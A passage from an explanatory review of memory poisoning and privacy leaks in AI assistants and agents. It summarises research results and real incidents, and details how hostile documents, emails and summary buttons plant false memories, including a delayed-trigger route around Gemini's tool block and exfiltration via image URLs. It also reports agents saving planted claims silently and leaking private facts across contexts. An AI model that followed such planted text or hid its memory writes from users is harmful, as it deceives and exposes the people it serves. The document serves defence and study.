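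The researchers attribute the gap to the design of the agents. Hermes saves more freely, consolidates its memory sooner and loads the result into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, which supports this explanation by ruling out a difference between models. It also means the benchmark doesn't show how other models would behave. In some tests, including those with email and web pages, the researchers put the hostile text into the prompt, labeled as external data, so the agent didn't have to fetch it as it would in real use.

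### High write rates on newer models

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six newer models. They made 700 pairs, each with an ordinary document, such as a news article or legal filing, and a false memory about the user. The memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details in 500 pairs, and actions, such as where an agent should upload files, in the other 200. One language model proposed templates for the attack text and another criticised the failures until they had a template that worked with many documents and false memories.

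When the models controlled the memory tool themselves, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about the user, Kimi-K2.6 saved 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64%. For memories about actions, the rates were 92%, 81% and 6.5%, respectively. When Claude declined, it often told the user that the document contained an embedded request to save something.

These rates depend heavily on the quality of the attack. A simpler version placed the false memory in an invented customer review at the end of the document. GPT-5.5 saved only 4% of those memories, but Kimi still saved 63%. Testing only this version could therefore have made GPT-5.5 look nearly immune.

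In a second arrangement, a separate model decided what to save after reading the user's question and the assistant's answer. It never received the document, so it could save the false memory only if the answer contained it. GPT-5.5's write rate for memories about the user fell to 75%. In a smaller test with 70 answers from GPT-5.4, the rate also depended on which separate model was used. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory in 27% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 76%. A company could therefore change its exposure by replacing this model, which its users never see.

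### Why the later stages matter more

To compare models on equal numbers of cases, Pulipaka and colleagues then put false memories into the store themselves and opened new sessions. In half of those sessions, the user's request was about the same subject as the false memory.

A model that selected relevant memories retrieved the false one in 90 to 98% of cases when its subject matched the task's, and in fewer than 20% when it didn't. When the retrieved memory was about an action, the agent did or attempted what the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of tasks on the matching subject, depending on the model, and in at most 17% of tasks on other subjects.

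The researchers say this happens because a false memory can look like useful background. For example, an invented health condition seems like something the assistant should consider, and developers train models to use such details. The assistant can then serve the attacker's aim while still appearing to answer the user's question.

Some search methods can retrieve a planted memory even when the request is about an unrelated subject. A common method ranks stored memories by how close their meaning is to the request and returns a fixed number of them. In tests where it returned the five closest of 40 to 60 memories, it retrieved at least 98% of the false memories about actions even for unrelated requests. The tested method had no minimum score, so it returned five memories even when none was relevant. Some products load all memories into every session, so they always include any planted ones.

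Pulipaka and colleagues also followed single attempts through all three stages. These are some of the results for requests on the matching subject, with a separate model selecting the memories:

| Model and type of false memory | Written | Retrieved, if written | Used, if retrieved | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, about the user | 94% | 96% | 46% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, about the user | 72% | 88% | 83% | 52% |
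| GPT-5.4, about actions | 81% | 90% | 86% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, about actions | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Kimi-K2.6, about actions | 83% | 98% | 82% | 66% |

GPT-5.4 wrote more memories about the user than Claude did, but the attack succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 overall because it used fewer of them. Comparing write rates alone would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order. For memories about actions, Claude was much safer because it almost never wrote them. Its two rates of 100% come from only three memories, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle a false memory planted by someone else. With unrelated requests, the whole chain succeeded in no more than 5% of attempts for any model in this comparison.

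When models didn't act on a false memory, they usually ignored it. Claude openly refused in 49 of the 134 traces where it didn't follow the attacker, and GPT-5.4 did so in 6 of 103. An ignored memory stays in the store for the next session, and the user gets no warning about it.

All of these percentages assume that the assistant reads the hostile document. Whether it does depends on what the user opens and where the attacker can publish. The researchers repeated some of their successful attacks in the real web interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi, and most of those worked too.

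### Improving one stage can hurt another

Zang and colleagues found that the same text has to work at all three stages, and that changes that make it more effective at one stage can make it less effective at the next. It would therefore be wrong to estimate the danger by combining the highest write rate from one study with the highest retrieval rate from another.

Researchers tested four existing attacks on four memory systems. Attackers often add words that match likely future requests so that their message is more likely to be retrieved. These added words competed with the message itself, lowering the average rate at which it was written to memory from 59% to 47%. When the researchers put the original text straight into memory, the search found it in 93% of cases. The rate fell to 78% when the memory system reworded the text before storing it, because the rewording removed some of the matching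 words.

The paper's own attack, PipePoison, runs each draft of the planted text through a copy of the whole process on the attacker's computer, finds the stage where it fails most, and revises the text for that stage. The attacker gets no feedback from the victim's system. Across 12 combinations of agent software and memory system, PipePoison changed the agent's later behaviour in 73% of attempts, compared with 54% for the best earlier attack. Without any planted text, agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of cases. The 73% already accounts for failures at every stage, so multiplying it by the write rate would count write failures twice.

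An attacker usually doesn't know which system will read the text, so the researchers tuned the text on three configurations and tested it on others. When the agent software, memory system, language model and search model all differed from those used in tuning, the attack still succeeded in 58 to 64% of attempts. Tuning the text harder on the attacker's own system raised success to 91% when the victim used the same configuration, but lowered it to between 46 and 58% on different ones.

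Ordinary settings also affected how often the attack succeeded. It worked in 34 to 39% of attempts when the assistant retrieved one memory per request, compared with 67 to 73% when it retrieved five. Increasing the number of harmless memories from 1,000 to 3,000 helped less, with the attack still succeeding in 59 to 69% of attempts. A company can therefore reduce the risk by having the assistant retrieve fewer memories, but the assistant will also miss more of the genuine ones.

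### One planted text over many tasks

Most of the experiments above check only one later session. Yang and colleagues followed agents through sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, such as arranging meetings, making payments and planning trips. They normally added hostile text to only one tool result, in the first task. The text was meant to make the agent do something specific in later tasks, such as transfer ten dollars to a given account or recommend a particular hotel.

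They compared five open-source memory systems:

- A-MEM keeps a note for each session and links related notes.
- Graphiti stores the session but retrieves short facts about how people and things are related.
- Letta has a small core memory that it supplies in every session, plus older material that it searches.
- Mem0 extracts separate facts from each session.
- Memora extracts facts and can also retrieve the original session behind a fact.

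The table shows results with GPT-5.6 Luna on tasks from a single area, such as banking, after another model had tuned the hostile text for each memory system:

| Memory system | Written | Later tasks in which the harness retrieved it | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded | Sequences with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
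| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Graphiti stored the hostile text every time, but the facts its search returned often omitted it. Graphiti would have scored as badly as any of the others if the test had checked only stored memory. The systems also retrieved different numbers of items, so the results compare complete set-ups and don't isolate the effect of how each one represents a memory.

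Tuning the text made the attack more successful on all five systems. With Letta, the attack succeeded in 46% of later tasks, up from 15%, mainly because the agent acted more often on what it retrieved.

With Graphiti, the tuned text worked in 4% of sequences during the task in which the agent read it, but in 30% it worked during at least one later task. A conventional prompt injection test ends with the first session, so it would have recorded only the 4%.

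Yang and colleagues also checked whether the retrieved text came from the original entry or from one that the system had written or changed later. The harness did not automatically save retrieved memories again, but it did save a record of what the agent had done. If the agent carried out the attacker's aim, that record could become a new memory supporting it. With the tuned text, 37% to 63% of the tasks that retrieved hostile content, depending on the system, retrieved at least one of these later entries. Deleting the original entry may therefore leave the later ones in place.

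**Other models.** The researchers also tested the text tuned for Luna on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. With all four models, the attack succeeded in the smallest share of later tasks when the memory system was Graphiti, but the order of the other systems changed. Letta retrieved the hostile text in every later task with GLM, yet the attack succeeded in only 15% of them. With Luna, Letta retrieved the text less often, but the attack succeeded in 46% of later tasks. The attack's success therefore depended on both the model and the memory system.

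In longer sequences that mixed several kinds of work, attacks generally succeeded less often as more sessions passed. The exception was Letta, where the success rate stayed at about 15% even after more than 30 sessions, probably because the hostile text in its core memory appeared in every session.

**Existing memories.** Most people who encounter such an attack will already have used their assistant for a while. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the mixed sequences after filling memory with about 50 harmless conversations:

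| Memory system | Later tasks with a success: empty memory | Later tasks with a success: existing history | Sequences with a success: empty memory | Sequences with a success: existing history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 47% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25% | 13% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32% | 22% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60% | 45% |

The hostile text now had to compete with genuine memories, and the attack became less effective on every system. Letta's rate per task fell the most, from the highest of any system to zero. The researchers suggest that existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory. An experiment that starts with an empty memory may therefore greatly overstate the risk to a regular user, though it may be realistic for someone who has just installed the assistant.

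In these results, assuming that the attack succeeds independently in each task overestimates how many sequences it affects. With Memora and an existing history, the attack succeeded in only 5.3% of later tasks, close to the 5% in the earlier example, but it caused harm in 45% of the sequences. The sequences had between 4 and 59 later tasks, and if success in each task had been independent, about 59% of the sequences would have included at least one success. The actual figure was lower because the successes clustered in some sequences. For A-MEM, the same calculation gives 55%, but the actual figure was 31%.

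### What prompt injection defences miss

Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt injection defences on the MPBench attacks. They divided the attacks into those with recognisable signs, such as a command or repetition, and those that looked like ordinary content, such as a false fact or an invented past success.

| Defence | All attacks detected | Harmless inputs flagged | Attacks with recognisable signs detected | Ordinary-looking attacks detected |
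|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 52% | 18% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | 29% | 11% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 68% | 28% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% | 84% | 43% |

DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more often than attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to inspect the text, was clearly the best of the four, but it missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 62%. Retraining PIGuard raised its detection rate to 48% but also caused more false alarms.

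Instructions to the assistant gave mixed results. Pulipaka and colleagues added a warning to the system prompt against saving information from outside documents unless the user confirmed it. GPT-5.4 still saved 97% of the false memories about the user. An automatically refined warning cut GPT-5.4's rate to zero and Kimi's to 6%. But when the attackers tuned their text against the refined warning, Kimi's rate rose to 65%, while GPT-5.4's reached only 3% and Claude's stayed at zero. Such a warning can work very well with one model and fail with another, so a company has to test it on the model it uses and against an attacker who knows about it.

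Zang and colleagues tested eight defences that act at different stages, including filters on incoming text and labels that mark memories from outside sources as untrusted. The attack still succeeded in 41 to 66% of attempts. The most effective defence, which found and reconciled contradictory memories, reduced success to between 41 and 48%. The memory store in those tests already contained the correct answers, and this defence has fewer memories to compare against when the false claim concerns something new. The attackers also didn't know which defence they faced, so the defences may work less well against attackers who do.

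Filters that check each memory by itself can also miss records that become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together or when a later event triggers them. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Gao and colleagues, MemPoison, in which filters accepted such records.

Dash and colleagues conclude that defences need to control what an agent may write to memory, as well as inspect what it reads. In Maria's case, a filter could not identify the false notice from its text alone, because a genuine notice from the supplier about a new address could use exactly the same words. The assistant would need to know who had sent the notice, or ask Maria to confirm the change with the supplier.

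## Planted memories in real products

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024. By May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that a stranger could use a document to add memories to it. Researchers have since planted content in the memory of other assistants, and Microsoft has found ordinary companies trying to do the same for marketing. A stored instruction can make an assistant act on it in every later session, while a false fact or a preference usually does harm only when a request depends on it.

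### Instructions

Rehberger found that ChatGPT's harness added saved memories to the end of the system prompt in every new chat. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes several ways outside material could create these memories. When he referred to a Google document in a chat, ChatGPT saved each bullet point in it as a separate memory. An uploaded image could also plant memories. Web pages were harder to use because ChatGPT read them but at first wouldn't call its memory tool. Rehberger got round this only some of the time, and concluded that a model's decision, rather than a firm block in the software, had prevented the calls.

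ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice above its response, and the user could click on it to read the new entry, so an attentive user could have caught the change. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. He disagreed because an outsider could add dozens of entries at once or delete all the existing ones, which would affect every future conversation.

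In June 2024 he sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration, which he later published as *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the stored entry was an instruction to pass on the user's conversations. The victim only had to open a hostile website or document in ChatGPT's macOS app. From then on, the app sent every message and reply, including those in new chats, to the attacker's server. It did this by putting the text in the web address of an invisible image, which it then loaded. The chats looked normal, but the user could still find the planted entry in the list of memories.

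OpenAI had introduced a check on such addresses in December 2023, but only for the web version. It fixed the macOS app in September 2024, the month it extended memory to Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The fix blocked this route for sending data out, but Rehberger wrote at the time that some information could still get past the check and that websites could still plant memories. Planting memories seems to have remained possible, since most of the attacks that Pulipaka and colleagues retried in the live ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi interfaces in 2026 succeeded.

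In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack that plants memories through session summaries. It attacked a travel chatbot that it had built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developers. Each user had a separate memory. At the end of a session, the service has a model summarise the conversation. The service can keep the summary for up to a year and adds it to the system instructions of later sessions.

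The attack went through these stages:

1. The attacker persuaded the victim to give the chatbot a link to a web page with hidden text.
2. The chatbot read the page and answered normally, because the hidden text was meant for the model that would write the summary.
3. That model recorded the hostile instructions under an invented topic, next to the user's real goals.
4. Days later the victim returned to book a trip. The chatbot made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's site, using its tool for reading web pages.

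The victim saw nothing unusual in either session. The developer could have found the attack in Bedrock's logs, which can record every prompt and response, or in its trace of the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

Amazon replied that developers can easily reduce the risk by switching on Bedrock Guardrails, a filter that Unit 42 had left off. Unit 42 agrees that the platform has no vulnerability here and that Amazon's protections can stop this attack, but it doesn't report testing the attack with them on. One of those protections, a pre-processing check, assesses the user's input, which in this case held only a link, so Guardrails would probably have to catch the hostile text in the linked page. Unit 42 also gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

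Gemini is a borderline case. Tenable (2025), another security company, reported to Google in April 2025 that hostile text in a user's search history could make Gemini leak saved personal details or the user's location, because Gemini used that history when writing its answers. For example, it could leak the data through a link in its reply to "Hello". Google rolled back the vulnerable model.

That text was already in the search history, so Gemini did not save it. The history worked as persistent memory because Gemini read it in later conversations. A user who checked only the list of saved memories would have missed the hostile text.

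### False facts

When Rehberger tested Gemini's memory in late 2024, Google already had a partial defence. Gemini generally didn't call sensitive tools while it was processing outside material, and this seemed to include the tool for saving memories. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how he got round this by delaying the save until the user's next message.

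A document led Gemini to add a condition to its summary, so that a common reply such as "yes" would make it save the attacker's details to memory. When the user then answered a harmless follow-up question, Gemini treated the answer as a request to save those details. The instruction stayed in that conversation, and only false facts entered memory. Gemini recorded that Rehberger was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. When he asked about his age, Gemini answered from the planted entry.

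The user could have noticed the attack from the condition in the summary's text, the linked indicator Gemini displayed when it saved something, or the false entries on the page of saved information. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, but left open whether the product team would fix the problem. Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual could still be significant. Techzine reported that Google took no further steps against the delayed trigger itself once no known route for sending data out remained. Tests by Dash and colleagues showed that the trick also works on OpenClaw and Hermes.

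The MemGhost attack (July 2026) is designed to be much harder for the user to notice. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write emails that lead an agent to save a falsehood without telling the user. The model practised on an imitation agent that the researchers ran themselves. The attacker then sent the victim's agent a single email and got no response to learn from.

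OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files, and the harness loads some of these into every session. In each test, Zhang and colleagues had the agent check a mailbox that contained one hostile email among harmless ones. They then opened a new session and asked a question relevant to the claim the email had tried to plant. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the claim without telling the user and the claim later influenced its behaviour. The claims concerned health, money, computer security, the reliability of information and disruption to the user's work, and some were false preferences.

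They tested three situations. In the first, the agent checked the mail on a schedule, with nobody watching. In the second, the user asked it to check the mail. In the third, the user also asked what it had checked and what actions it had taken. Each figure in the table comes from 56 test cases:

| Attacks that succeeded without the user being told | Scheduled check | User asks for a mail check | User also asks what the agent did |
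|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 88% | 75% | 2% |
| Hermes with GPT-5.4 | 82% | 52% | 4% |
| Test agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 71% | 20% |
| Test agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 48% | 23% |

Scheduled checks are the easiest to exploit because an agent may notify the user only under preset conditions, such as when an urgent message arrives. If Maria's assistant checked her mail overnight, it could save a false address for invoices without notifying her.

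Asking the agent for an account of its actions nearly eliminated hidden successes with GPT-5.4, but OpenClaw still stored the false claim in 68% of cases and later acted on it in 48%. The user would have to read the account, recognise the problem and delete the entry. Another model, MiniMax-M2.5, stored the claim in 98% of cases when the user had asked it to check mail, but it usually exposed the attempt by accident because its reasoning appeared in the reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these attacks may become harder to notice as agents learn to work without such commentary.

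The attack also depended on well-crafted emails. Simpler emails, which openly told the agent to save something silently, never got anything into memory with GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a casual attacker would probably fail against those models. An attacker with the trained email writer would not need to redesign the attack for each victim, because its emails also worked on agents it had not been trained against.

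The success rates probably overstate the risk to a typical user, for several reasons:

- Zhang and colleagues began with 200 candidate claims and kept only the 108 that changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when they put the claims straight into its memory. An arbitrary false fact would often have less effect.
- Every agent started with a clean workspace. Yang and colleagues found that an existing history of harmless conversations made attacks less effective.
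- The tests assume that the email has already reached the inbox, so they leave out spam filters.

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments in isolated test environments, with no real users. They built the two Claude agents themselves with Anthropic's toolkit, so those agents' results don't describe a finished Anthropic product. The researchers said they would notify the affected developers before publication, but the paper includes no vendor responses and mentions no fixes.

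### Commercial preferences

The clearest evidence of planted memories outside research comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had spent 60 days examining links to AI assistants in email traffic and had found 50 different prompts that tried to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at over 50, a figure that seems to come from the number of prompts.

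The prompts were typically hidden behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company, for example as a trusted source. Some prompts included complete marketing copy with product features. Companies can get the code for these buttons from free tools marketed as a way to get more mentions in AI answers.

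After Microsoft's demonstration with a fictional website, the assistant's saved memories listed the site as a trusted source. Microsoft did not measure how often the 50 real prompts from 31 companies had this effect, or whether any of them changed a later recommendation. It says only that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a recommended cloud provider is hypothetical.

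Users can see the full prompt by hovering over the link, and again in the chat after clicking it. Most assistants also show the saved entry in their memory settings. But few people are likely to read a long web address before clicking a summary button, and they may have forgotten the click by the time a biased recommendation appears.

Microsoft says that Copilot filters known attack patterns, distinguishes users' instructions from outside content and lets users inspect their memories. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Distinguishing instructions from outside content may not help much here, because the text a company uses to plant a memory arrives as the user's own message. For the same reason, these prompts don't fit the definition of prompt injection used so far.

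Microsoft also published searches that help security teams find such links in email and Teams messages. The searches match words such as "remember" and "trusted" in the pre-filled prompt, so a company could evade them by using different words.

The planted preference could also help someone other than the company. Microsoft points out that a site may have comments or a forum. If the assistant treats the whole site as authoritative, it may give more weight to a hostile comment there.

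### When the user clicked and the claim is true

Not all of this is clearly an attack. Every company Microsoft identified was a real business, and some of the claims may well have been accurate. The subtitle of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), "When Optimization Becomes Manipulation", suggests that some optimization is acceptable.

One could argue that this is just marketing. Companies have always tried to get customers to remember them, and adjusting websites to rank higher in search results is an established business. The user chose to click, could have read the prompt and can delete the entry. Nobody stole a password or broke into an account. If a steel supplier is reliable, an assistant that remembers this may be useful to Maria.

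The other answer is that the user agreed only to a summary. The button doesn't mention memory, and its effect continues long after the summary is finished. Microsoft compares the technique to adware, software that keeps showing advertisements without the user's informed consent. A planted preference is harder to recognise than a pop-up advertisement because it affects what looks like impartial advice.

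A planted memory can mislead even when it is true. Suppose Maria clicks on a summary button in a supplier's newsletter, and her assistant saves an accurate note that the supplier wrote about its own fast deliveries. A month later she asks the assistant to compare five suppliers, and it puts that one first because it has no such note about the others.

An entry about a reliable site can still be false, for example if the assistant records that Maria regards the site as a trusted source when she has never thought about the matter. Such an entry meets the definition of memory poisoning used here, which requires false or hostile content. An accurate description of a product arguably doesn't, even if Maria never agreed to store it. Microsoft's definition covers both cases because it applies to unauthorised instructions or "facts".

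Consent seems a better test than truth for whether an assistant should save something. A button labelled "Remember us as a trusted source" could produce the same entry as a planted memory, but hardly anyone would call it an attack. Truth still matters for judging the damage, since a false bank account in memory is far more dangerous than a flattering description of a supplier.

### Use outside research

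Criminal use appears to be uncommon so far. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* cites David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, as saying that attackers were not yet using the technique broadly and that most demonstrations came from security researchers. This is one practitioner's assessment, not a survey, but it is somewhat more credible because security companies have more reason to exaggerate a threat than to play it down.

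Kasabji's view is compatible with Microsoft's findings if "attackers" means criminals and spies, because Microsoft says every case it found involved a legitimate business, not hackers or scammers. Commercial use of the technique had therefore begun by early 2026, though nobody has shown how well it works.

Microsoft's count is also a poor guide to the total. It covers links in email traffic over 60 days, so it would miss buttons that people encountered only on websites, and hidden text in documents or emails of the kind used by Rehberger and by Zhang and colleagues. On the other hand, Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked on the 50 prompts it counted, and some may have had no effect.

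In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a threat model from the security company Forcepoint and noted that people had demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. TechRadar also cautioned that researchers have done little to test such attacks under realistic conditions. In none of the cases described here is a criminal known to have harmed a real user through a planted memory.

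This is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary malware. Kasabji notes that memory poisoning may leave no malicious program, stolen password or compromised account for standard security tools to detect. If Maria's company paid an invoice to a fraudulent account, its investigators would probably look for a hacked mailbox first. They would find the real cause only if they also checked what the assistant had stored and when.

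## Leaks of earlier user data

A leak exposes Maria's data to the wrong person or in the wrong setting, unlike a planted memory, which puts a stranger's text into her sessions. To recognise a leak, an investigator has to establish whose data appeared, who saw it and in what setting.

Suppose Maria's assistant has a note that she is working shorter hours because of medical treatment. The note could get out in several ways:

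| What happens | Who sees Maria's data | Type of leak | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant mentions the treatment in a letter it drafts from Maria to her landlord | Her landlord | Wrong setting | The model's judgement |
| Tom, a colleague, asks the company's assistant who can cover Thursday, and the answer mentions her treatment | Tom | Between users | Shared storage or search |
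| Tom opens his chat history and finds the title of one of Maria's chats | Tom | Serving fault | Ordinary software around the model |

The assistant was allowed to read Maria's notes when it wrote on her behalf, so storing her data separately from Tom's would not have kept the treatment out of the letter. A model better at withholding private information would not have fixed Tom's chat history either, because models do not control what that list displays.

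### Contextual integrity

A list of forbidden topics would be a poor guide for Maria's assistant, because she wants her doctor to know about the treatment and her personnel department has to know about the hours. *Contextual integrity*, an account of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004, fits the problem better. It holds that the norms of the setting where someone shared information still apply to that information later. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns and what norms govern their relationship.

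*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to memory. The test uses ten invented people, each with about 147 stored facts on subjects such as health, money, housing and legal trouble. A model received all of one person's facts as memories and completed about 46 tasks, each of which involved writing for that person to someone such as a loan officer or a landlord. In an average task, about 7 facts were necessary to share, 84 were inappropriate to share, and the rest were too debatable to count. GPT-5 labelled the facts while playing people with strong, moderate and weak privacy concerns, and the researchers used a label only if all three agreed.

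The benchmark has two scores. *Completeness* is the average share of the necessary facts that a message included. For *Violation@5*, the model writes each message five times. The score is the share of facts that appeared at least once in a message where they didn't belong, counting only facts that should stay out of at least one task. A score of 25% means that a quarter of these facts leaked at least once, not that a quarter of the messages contained a leak.

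Such a score rises quickly with use, just as a planted note becomes more likely to cause harm over many sessions. A fact with a 1% chance of leaking into any one message has about an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 independent messages (40 tasks with five attempts each).

| Model | Inappropriate facts that appeared at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
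| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o leaked the least but also omitted the most information that the tasks needed. Models that leaked less didn't always omit more, since GPT-5 did better than o3 on both measures and Mistral did badly on both. The trade-off was clearer when the researchers changed GPT-5's instructions. When they told it to put privacy above everything else, it leaked less and omitted more. Telling it that success mattered most had the opposite effect. Only one change reduced leaks with almost no loss of usefulness, which was having a Qwen3 model reason before it answered.

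GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Five attempts at each task raised the 40-task figure to 25.1%. Independent attempts would have leaked about 40%, so the repeated attempts leaked some of the same facts and some new ones. A tester who ran each task once would have missed more than half of the facts leaked over five attempts.

GPT-5 usually picked the right subject but then failed to choose between details within it. In messages to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts and leaked 14% of the financial facts that didn't belong there. In messages to an emergency room, it included 71% of the necessary health facts and leaked 25% of the health facts that didn't belong. Some errors were cruder, such as a message to a financial aid office that gave the date the user's doctor had raised his blood pressure medication.

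These rates may overstate the risk in a real product. The researchers put every fact into the context and prompted the models to consider the memories when constructing a response. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, because the researchers judged it against labels it had written. All eight models are now old.

### What newer tests add

*PrivacyBench* (2025) gives a more hopeful result for prompts. In multi-turn conversations, assistants revealed a user's secrets 15.8% of the time, and a privacy instruction in the system prompt lowered this to 5.1%. This is consistent with CIMemories, where strict prompts also reduced leaks. A leak rate alone doesn't show whether the assistant became too secretive to be useful.

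*Privacy Collapse* (2026) used CIMemories to test models after harmless-looking extra training, such as training for helpfulness, and found that they became worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones. An operator who customises a model therefore has to repeat the privacy tests. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the question from facts to preferences. For example, a model that remembers Maria likes jokes in its replies should still leave them out of a letter to the tax office.

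Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues provide the best evidence on current models in *PiSAs* (2026). They wrote 265 workplace scenarios in which several people share one assistant system. For every fact, they recorded whether the task required it and which users could see it, which let them measure leaks into the wrong setting separately from leaks to the wrong user.

In the simplest arrangement, one agent had all the data and a strong instruction to protect privacy. It first gathered the facts relevant to a task and then made a decision from them:

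| Model | Inappropriate facts gathered in at least one of three runs | Necessary facts gathered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 97% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 98% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 99% |

The first column counts facts that the agent passed to its own decision step, some of which may not have reached the final message. People who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 86.5% of the judgments about what was appropriate, so some of the "violations" are disputable.

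How often GPT-5.6 Sol gathered personal details depended heavily on how they related to the task. It gathered 0.2% of those unrelated to the task and 36% of private details attached to something useful, such as the medical appointment that explains why a colleague is busy from 10 to 11. For facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision, the rate was 43%. A test that hides an obviously irrelevant secret in memory could therefore find almost no leaks in a model that regularly discloses why people are unavailable.

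A separate program that checks what the agent has gathered can remove much of this. Two such filters reduced Sol's violations from 25% to 6%, but the share of necessary facts included fell from 97% to 78% with one and 75% with the other. If Maria can read a draft before it is sent, she may prefer to delete stray details herself.

### When users share a memory

Gupta and colleagues also gave each user a separate agent that could see only that user's data and had to ask the other agents for anything else. They then added a private memory store for each agent and a common one that all the agents could read and write. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the share of necessary facts that the agents found by 14 to 25 percentage points, depending on the privacy instruction. It also raised the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user's agent from 15–28% to 36–50%.

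Under the strictest instruction, inappropriate facts in the agents' messages to one another fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, mainly because the agents read the common store instead of asking each other. A company that audited only the messages would conclude that memory had improved privacy. The stores lasted for a single task, so the experiment doesn't show how much would leak over weeks of use.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested deliberate extraction with an attack called MEXTRA on two GPT-4o agents, one that queries hospital records and one that shops online. Each agent kept 200 past requests in a single memory not divided by user. For each new request, the harness retrieved the three or four most similar old ones as examples. The attacker, who could only send ordinary requests, asked for those examples in a form that fitted the agent's normal output. Thirty attempts extracted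 50 different requests from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent, or 25% and 13% of their memories.

The attempts retrieved 55 and 27 different records, and the agents disclosed nearly all of them to the attacker. The attack was limited because the search kept returning the same records. The hospital agent matched requests by spelling, and switching to a search that matched them by meaning reduced the number extracted from 50 to as few as 20. That change slows an attacker down but still lets one user obtain another's records. If the harness had searched only the attacker's own records, the attack would have recovered no one else's.

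### Contamination without disclosure

One user's data can also affect another user who never sees it. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital user who tells an agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition. When a colleague who means the calendar year asks for a patient count, the agent gives the wrong number.

The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. They then gave related tasks to other users, choosing only tasks that GPT-4o completed correctly without the shared history:

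| Shared data | Later answers that changed | After cleaning the stored text |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital database MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |
| Hospital database eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Simulated Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

The cleaning step used a model to remove personal conventions before the harness stored a conversation. It worked well on chat messages, but the hospital agent also stored program code, and a rounding rule could remain in the code after the model had removed the sentence explaining it. On eICU without cleaning, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers, so users would rarely have noticed a failure.

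The researchers chose these tasks because a convention might affect them, so the rates don't show how often ordinary work goes wrong. The rates also measure changed answers, not disclosed secrets. But a private detail in a stored record would enter the other user's context by the same path.

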